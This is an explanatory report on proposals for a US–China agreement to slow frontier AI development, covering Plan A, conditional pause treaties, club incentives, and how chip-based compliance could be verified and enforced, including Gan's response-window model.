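In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a different design in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2040* with five co-authors.

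Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes how the two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. They would then let companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training stronger models, up to a limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to research how to make more advanced AI safe.

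The two designs differ partly over how long an agreement could last. Scher and colleagues think the technical problem might take decades to solve, so they want an agreement that can last as long. The AI Futures Project doubts that any agreement would. It points to nuclear treaties that have lapsed, and estimates that each side could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips. A secret project using those chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, which is long enough for Plan A but may be too short for a halt of several decades.

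The draft agreement also forbids people to publish dangerous advances, whereas Plan A relies on openness. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents Plan A as an arms control deal built on research transparency. Openness would show each government what its rival was doing and let outside scientists look for danger, but it would also give every new method to anyone with hidden chips. Plan A tries to limit that risk by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which are easier to see.

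*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to deal with the chips that the United States and China would still have if a deal between them collapsed. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's newer chips. Alternatively, the United States could build data centres in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Canada and Mongolia might reasonably want something in return for hosting data centres that could be attacked.

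The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for making decisions. Suppose American officials think the next rise in the ceiling is safe and Chinese officials do not. If either country can block the rise, the one that is behind can delay until it catches up, but if neither can, the ceiling restrains nobody. The draft agreement does address this, by keeping its limits in place until both powers agree to change them.

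Plan A also assumes that the United States makes only good choices while other countries follow their own interests, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail what would happen. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it provides almost no evidence that a real government would follow the plan.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

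*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that governments agree now on conditions for pausing AI development later. Governments that reject both an immediate halt and a managed pace of development might still accept this. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable.

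An agreement to pause only if a trigger is met should be easier to sign than the draft agreement, because a government that thinks the danger is remote expects never to have to pause. But governments could disagree about whether the trigger had been met, and AI could advance considerably while they argued. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, the fast end of the UN panel's range, agents would be handling tasks nearly three times as long after a six-month dispute. The leading country would also have the most to lose from a pause then.

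Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and copies may already have spread. A conditional treaty can reduce this problem by setting its trigger well below the level that people fear, but this removes some of what made the treaty easy to sign.

A still weaker version is to prepare for a pause without deciding when to pause. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking them. Neither government would have to give anything up yet, so this proposal best fits what the two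 have already agreed.

### A few countries or all of them?

A rule on frontier training can start with a few members but eventually needs nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Their proposal therefore starts with two powers and uses benefits and pressure to bring in the rest. A small council can also change a limit quickly, which a conference of 193 governments could not.

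Camelli and de Mooij reply that rules written by a club reflect the power of its members. Their argument is strongest for the everyday use of AI, where nearly every country has something at stake and a delay of a year does limited harm. It is weaker for frontier training, since most UN members have no large training runs to restrain. These countries could still help by refusing to host an unregulated developer, and would be more willing if they had helped write the rules.

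Small groups of countries can draw others in when being excluded does economic harm. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about forty members, writes non-binding standards against money laundering that most of the world tries to follow, because banks are wary of countries on its lists. In a 2015 model of climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus similarly found that large groups of countries with ambitious targets hold together only if they penalise outsiders, and that a modest tariff can be enough.

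This might work for AI as in the following invented example. A country gains 3 by keeping lax rules that attract developers. Its exports of AI-related goods are worth 10 to it, but if it stays outside a club with strict rules, it loses the share it sells to members. It therefore joins only if the club buys more than 30 per cent of those exports. A club that buys 20 per cent fails to attract it, however many members the club has. If a large economy joins and the share rises to 40 per cent, the country joins too, and the threat of losing its market may then persuade another country to follow.

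If the club also offers computing worth 1.5, the country joins once the club buys more than 15 per cent of its exports, so the original 20 per cent is now enough. Combining access with exclusion can therefore work where either alone would fail.

Offers of chips, models and market access appeal to different countries. Chips appeal most to a country that wants its own data centres but cannot make the chips for them. Access to models helps sooner, because hospitals and companies can use them without a data centre, but the supplier can withdraw it within hours. European governments experienced this when President Trump ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its best models. Market access is the only one of the three that Europe or India could offer on a large scale without leading in AI.

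Plan A offers the widest range of benefits, including data centres on members' own territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. But Astral Codex Ten describes the countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would have to trust those two to keep providing these benefits long after both had secured what they needed.

### Sovereignty, abuse of power and incumbents

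Most proposals address the sovereignty objection by leaving enforcement to each country. Trager and colleagues propose certifying governments instead of companies, and Plan A would let each government regulate its own developers while other governments watch. Camelli and de Mooij want countries' rules to be compatible but not necessarily identical. These approaches work well unless a government refuses to act.

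The draft agreement allows force in that case and justifies it as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is a weak legal basis, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data centre is not one. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined. The moral argument is better, because if one country's experiment could kill everyone, its neighbours have a much stronger reason to intervene than they would in its ordinary affairs. But that argument depends entirely on evidence of the danger, which the countries most likely to be attacked are least likely to accept.

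A government that tracks large computers and questions scientists could also use those powers against its critics at home. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that a race to superintelligence is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. They would keep the new powers narrow, make their use more transparent and place them under several countries' control.

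That reply is less convincing about the council. The draft doesn't prevent the United States and China from acting together against everyone else. They could amend the agreement without the other members' consent, or approve exceptions that let both train large models while bombing a third country that tried to do the same. Adding members to the council would make this harder, but it would also let more countries veto an urgent change.

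The last objection is that limits protect whoever is already ahead. Belfield replies that a high threshold affects only companies rich enough to train frontier models, for which compliance costs little. That answers a start-up with a modest model, but not a challenger trying to cross the threshold for the first time. The problem is worse under the draft agreement, which would let developers keep using models already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations but forbid anyone to train a new one on that scale. Between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025. Many have published weights, so the advantage would not belong only to a few large companies.

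Plan A aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios, and open research would help challengers catch up. Bayer would instead make large technology companies members of her proposed treaty organisation. Governments would keep a veto over basic ethical standards, while companies could help write technical rules and would have to lobby in the open. She argues that companies often agree on standards faster than hostile governments do. But companies may agree on standards that suit themselves, and a newcomer without a seat would have to accept them.

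## Could compliance with an AI agreement be checked and enforced?

Plan A, the conditional treaty and the draft agreement on superintelligence all assume that rival governments could find out what each other's AI chips are doing. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras today, but working out what thousands of chips are computing without learning the owner's secrets is much harder.

### What a verifier must establish

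*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each government declares its large groups of chips and what they were used for, and a verifier checks the declaration. Suppose a company declares that it used 20,000 chips throughout March to answer customers' questions and train a medical model. The verifier needs evidence that the company did this work, that the model follows the agreed rules, that the two jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, and that nobody has another 20,000 chips that went undeclared.

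A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If three of them would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time but the search for undeclared chips would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the government would have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Spending more on the three stronger checks would hardly change that. Small violations of several kinds can also add up to a large one.

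Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. This spares hobbyists and most companies, but it also omits small-scale uses of a dangerous model that is already trained.

### How many chips does a violation take?

In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of them would reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Less precise arithmetic can raise each chip's speed to around 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would let 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ in less than twelve days.

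A lower ceiling therefore requires more accurate checks. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 1 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips, enough to break a ceiling of 10²⁴ every month. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁶ with the same 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. The draft agreement's low ceiling makes a dangerous training run less likely, but it also makes the inspectors' job much harder.

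Any fixed ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a job that takes 1,000 chips a month to finish would need only 333 chips to finish in the same time after one year, 111 after two and 12 after four. Twelve is fewer than the sixteen chips that their draft would let anyone keep outside a declared facility. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but the rules would eventually cover equipment that small businesses own.

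Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. Verification could still give governments time to study the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. Limits on chip production and on costly experiments would give governments more time.

Limits on research need their own checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidates, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher accepts that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. How easily inspectors could detect restricted research depends largely on whether it needs large experiments. Inspectors already watching big clusters could notice those, but they would miss ideas worked out on paper, which use no chips.

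### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could enter each new chip in a registry like Belfield's as it leaves the factory, and watch the doors of the data centre where it ends up. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry and begin counting chips within a year if they wanted to.

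Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1 per cent of the chips registered at a data centre are missing, checking 300 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But sampling can only check registered chips. Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips without any central record, and registering them would take sales records, intelligence work and a good deal of cooperation from their owners.

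A server could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The method reveals only a rough location, which makes it easier for a government to accept. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts that key can make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a reliable version would take two to four years.

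*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that techniques tested on chip exports could later serve an international agreement. One technique it describes is a live video tour, in which a remote auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It rates this method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive. The United States now has a reason to test such techniques, since its November export-control rule covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

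Undeclared chips are the hardest to find. Satellite images, electricity records and company accounts can raise suspicion, but an AI data centre looks much like other industrial buildings from above. Scher and Thiergart expect such searches to work mainly for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. By the arithmetic above, a site of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in two months, and smaller sites that a search might miss could still exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ many times a year.

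Arms control inspectors rely heavily on monitoring equipment they leave on site. Uppsala University (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. It recommends the same priority for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing first and site visits as a backstop. A yearly visit alone would be little use for monitoring a 29-day training run.

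### Seeing what the chips do

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would gather evidence in a different way and could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it works | How it protects secrets | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Agreed code examines encrypted data and releases only a result | Some features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
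| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Both sides vet the devices, and analysis takes place on isolated computers | Designs exist; demonstrations still needed |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | The readings do not contain the model, and a jointly guarded cluster repeats the work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
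| Whistleblower programmes | Staff confidentially report false declarations | Narrow questions, asked in private | Usable now; reliability uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | An agreed list of subjects | Usable now; reliability uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | No protection for the country under investigation | In use already; reliability uncertain |

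The main way to test a declaration is to repeat part of the work. Developers save copies of the model at intervals during training. A verifier randomly picks a stretch between two copies, repeats that training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result roughly matches the second copy. The developer does not know which stretch the verifier will choose, so a few repeats can test a long run.

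This requires a cluster that both sides trust with the model. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips, while the country under inspection controls the building's outside connections and searches people as they leave. The cluster would take in large amounts of secret data and output little more than "pass" or "fail". This is a promising way to resolve the old conflict between openness and security, but nobody has built such a cluster for two hostile governments. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method will take one to five years to develop.

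Repeating the declared work also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To check that, the verifier has to compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. Even an honest account may not add up exactly, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. Verifiers have to allow for this without giving a dishonest operator room to hide another job.

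Security features inside the chip would avoid much of this guesswork. With a technique called Confidential Computing, the owner and the inspector each supply encrypted data, and the hardware runs only a program that both have read. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, and argues that the United States and China could verify a treaty this way without revealing their secrets. But the partners in that demonstration wanted it to work. Securing the chips against a state with a large budget and physical control of them would be much harder. In 2024 alone, companies and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Flaws built into hardware are often impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

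A faster option is to put the security hardware beside the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a small processor that monitors the chip from inside a sealed box. The box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They expect the design to take one to two years, and manufacturing the devices and fitting them to existing chips to take about another year. Each government would still have to confirm that the other had not hidden anything in the design.

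Inspectors would need even less access to check limits on the connections between chips. To train a large model, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data. A chatbot can answer questions using far fewer chips, and the text it sends out contains very little data. Inspectors could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict each group's connection to the outside world. The owner could still serve customers, and inspectors would check cables and network equipment without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart considered this feasible within a year. The restriction would hamper honest users who work with images or video, and it would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

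### What the prototypes have shown

Until recently, most of these ideas were untested. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested one of them by attaching a current sensor to a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip worked with seventeen language models and ran twenty-five non-AI programs. From the current alone, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model.

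They then made 680 more recordings with four kinds of disguise that an operator might use to make training look like ordinary use. A detector prepared for disguises in general, but not for the one being tested, still caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four. That is better than sceptics of this method had reason to expect. But the fourth disguise hid more of the training, and a government with a large budget would try many more than four.

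*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continued this work in November, also using measurements from an H200. Results from one type of chip on a test bench are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a data center hall with 100,000 chips of several types, shared power supplies and a hostile owner.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power use, so it needs no new sensors. It also doesn't slow the chips, whereas an earlier method that relied on detailed internal counters made programs take many times longer. But the readings come from the machine being checked, so a verifier would need some assurance that the owner had not altered them.

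Experiments also support the idea of restricting connections. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests on AI chips in which these limits separated training from ordinary use, as theory predicted. At about the same time, Amodo Design, which provides instrumented hardware for AI security research, built a prototype that limits the connections of a single tray of chips.

Network taps are further behind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that splits the light in a data centre's optical cables and computes a "fingerprint" of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The owner keeps the data. The verifier can later request a random portion and check it against the code, so the owner cannot change the data undetected after learning which portion the verifier wants. Neither side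 has to trust a processor that the other controls. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes taps like these as the default in a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unresolved questions, including whether the split signal would be strong enough and whether factories could make enough equipment.

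The verification methods that are ready now mostly require people to inspect sites in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection and power monitoring as deployable, but finds that several of the tools a treaty would most need are still being researched, including meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verification and enforcement, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip mechanisms. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed in 2030. This is a problem because governments with little experience of working together are the least likely to admit inspectors.

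Whistleblowers could help in the meantime. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its Gemini models. If each of 200 people in a secret project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because employees influence and watch each other and a government would choose loyal ones. Secret projects will also need fewer people as AI does more of the work of building AI.

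### Gan's clock

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint. The response window is the time its rival has to act before the advance becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that window changes while two countries pause their frontier AI development.

The model begins with diffusion, meaning that the country behind learns from the country in front. Its progress each month is:

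own research + δ × the gap between the two countries

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, δ is 10.6 per cent, and 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer than the original lag. In a simplified case, the follower at first advances 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion. At that pace, a six-month lag is a gap of 29.4 units. Once the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 1.95 units a month, so it advances 2.95 in total. It needs about twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, is calibrated to give the same twelve months.

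Those twelve months are the catch-up time. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader would need to restart its own programme. Gan's main example assumes an instant restart, so the two are equal. Both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause. The gap in ability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.

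Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from a race. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 3.2, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. Cheating is no longer better than a mutual pause once the chance of discovery within the window reaches 32 per cent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

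With a shorter window, the monitors have to find a violation faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more a mutual pause is worth to it than a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
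| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the two governments would rather race than pay for it. If they also carry out matching safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the example's 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. The pause in Plan A would be longer than the one in the example, at five years.

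Time also runs out faster when the two sides have equal computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between them could not begin at the original cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost. China might accept restraint more readily once it had caught up, but the agreement would then be harder to police. The time limit exists because computing power keeps growing. The draft superintelligence agreement would let its council cap chip production, and a cap that held would extend the time limit or remove it.

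These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took much of the calibration from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The paper has a single author and is only a few weeks old, so other researchers have had little time to test it. It counts the resources used for monitoring but leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare. Including that risk would make cooperation harder. The model also treats the point at which the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that waited the whole 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first.

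The results also depend heavily on the size of the danger. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The specific dates are less believable than the general point that monitoring becomes more expensive as the window shrinks.

Deterrence in this model also provides only limited protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. That would be a poor basis for an agreement meant to prevent human extinction, though it might be tolerable if a breakout brought only a commercial advantage. Gan's formula implies that cutting the success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what either country would gain.

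### What happens after a violation?

The first sign of cheating will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at the site, ask for a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips, and finally impose partial penalties. For a serious and proven breach, they list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared benefits or security guarantees, and cyber or military attack. The other parties could also stop complying.

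A government can blame a private company for a violation, and may be telling the truth. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their territory. A host government should usually notice a violation before a foreign inspector does, so its failure to report one would be evidence that it was involved.

Cutting off a country's chip supply is one of the more practical penalties, since so few companies make the best chips. But it works slowly, because the country keeps the chips it already has. If computing power normally doubles every six months, a country that receives no new chips for a year ends up with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The penalty is heavy over several years but does little against a breakout that takes six months. It also works poorly against a country that makes its own chips, as China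 is trying to do.

Engineers could make the penalty immediate by building chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews a digital licence. The regulator could then disable the chips by refusing to renew it. Few governments would let a rival disable chips that their hospitals and banks rely on, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve such a refusal. Alternatively, the verifier could see each renewal without being able to block it, which would still provide information but remove the penalty.

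The threat in Gan's model is to resume development, which requires no court or council. In the main example, the threat is credible because a country that restarts gets a payoff of 1, compared with 0.6 if it waits. But restarting also brings back the danger that led to the agreement. Under the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let its rival go ahead than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until safety research has made a race more survivable, after about six months. A government that believed the worst warnings about AI would therefore find this threat hardest to make, and would need another penalty that didn't involve building more AI.

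False alarms could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of chips used for hidden training and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 100 of them used for hidden training, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so only 9 per cent of its alarms would be right. If the verifier acted only after a second, independent alarm, about 98 of the chips used for hidden training and 10 of the others would still be flagged, and 91 per cent of those alarms would be right. In practice, the same unusual program might cause both false alarms, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence.

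Gan's model assumes that every finding is true. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a random memory error or a fault in the checking software. A verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, and the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction are a warning against doing so. But if everyone gets used to faults, a cheater can dismiss real evidence of a violation as another fault. The article recommends testing the system beforehand to learn the common false alarms and their causes. Before either party accuses the other, they could then agree how many unexplained mismatches in a month would justify a visit.

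Investigating a suspected violation carefully leaves less time to respond to it. In Gan's example, if the leader needs two months before it can restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Diplomats could easily take two months to request an explanation, receive it, argue about it and arrange an inspection. The parties could agree in advance to keep suspect chips switched off until the investigation ends, and inspectors can check the power supply to confirm that they are off. An innocent owner would lose some days of work, for which the parties could compensate it from a common fund. This would not help with an undeclared cluster, where the other side would have to either act on incomplete evidence or give the suspected programme more time.
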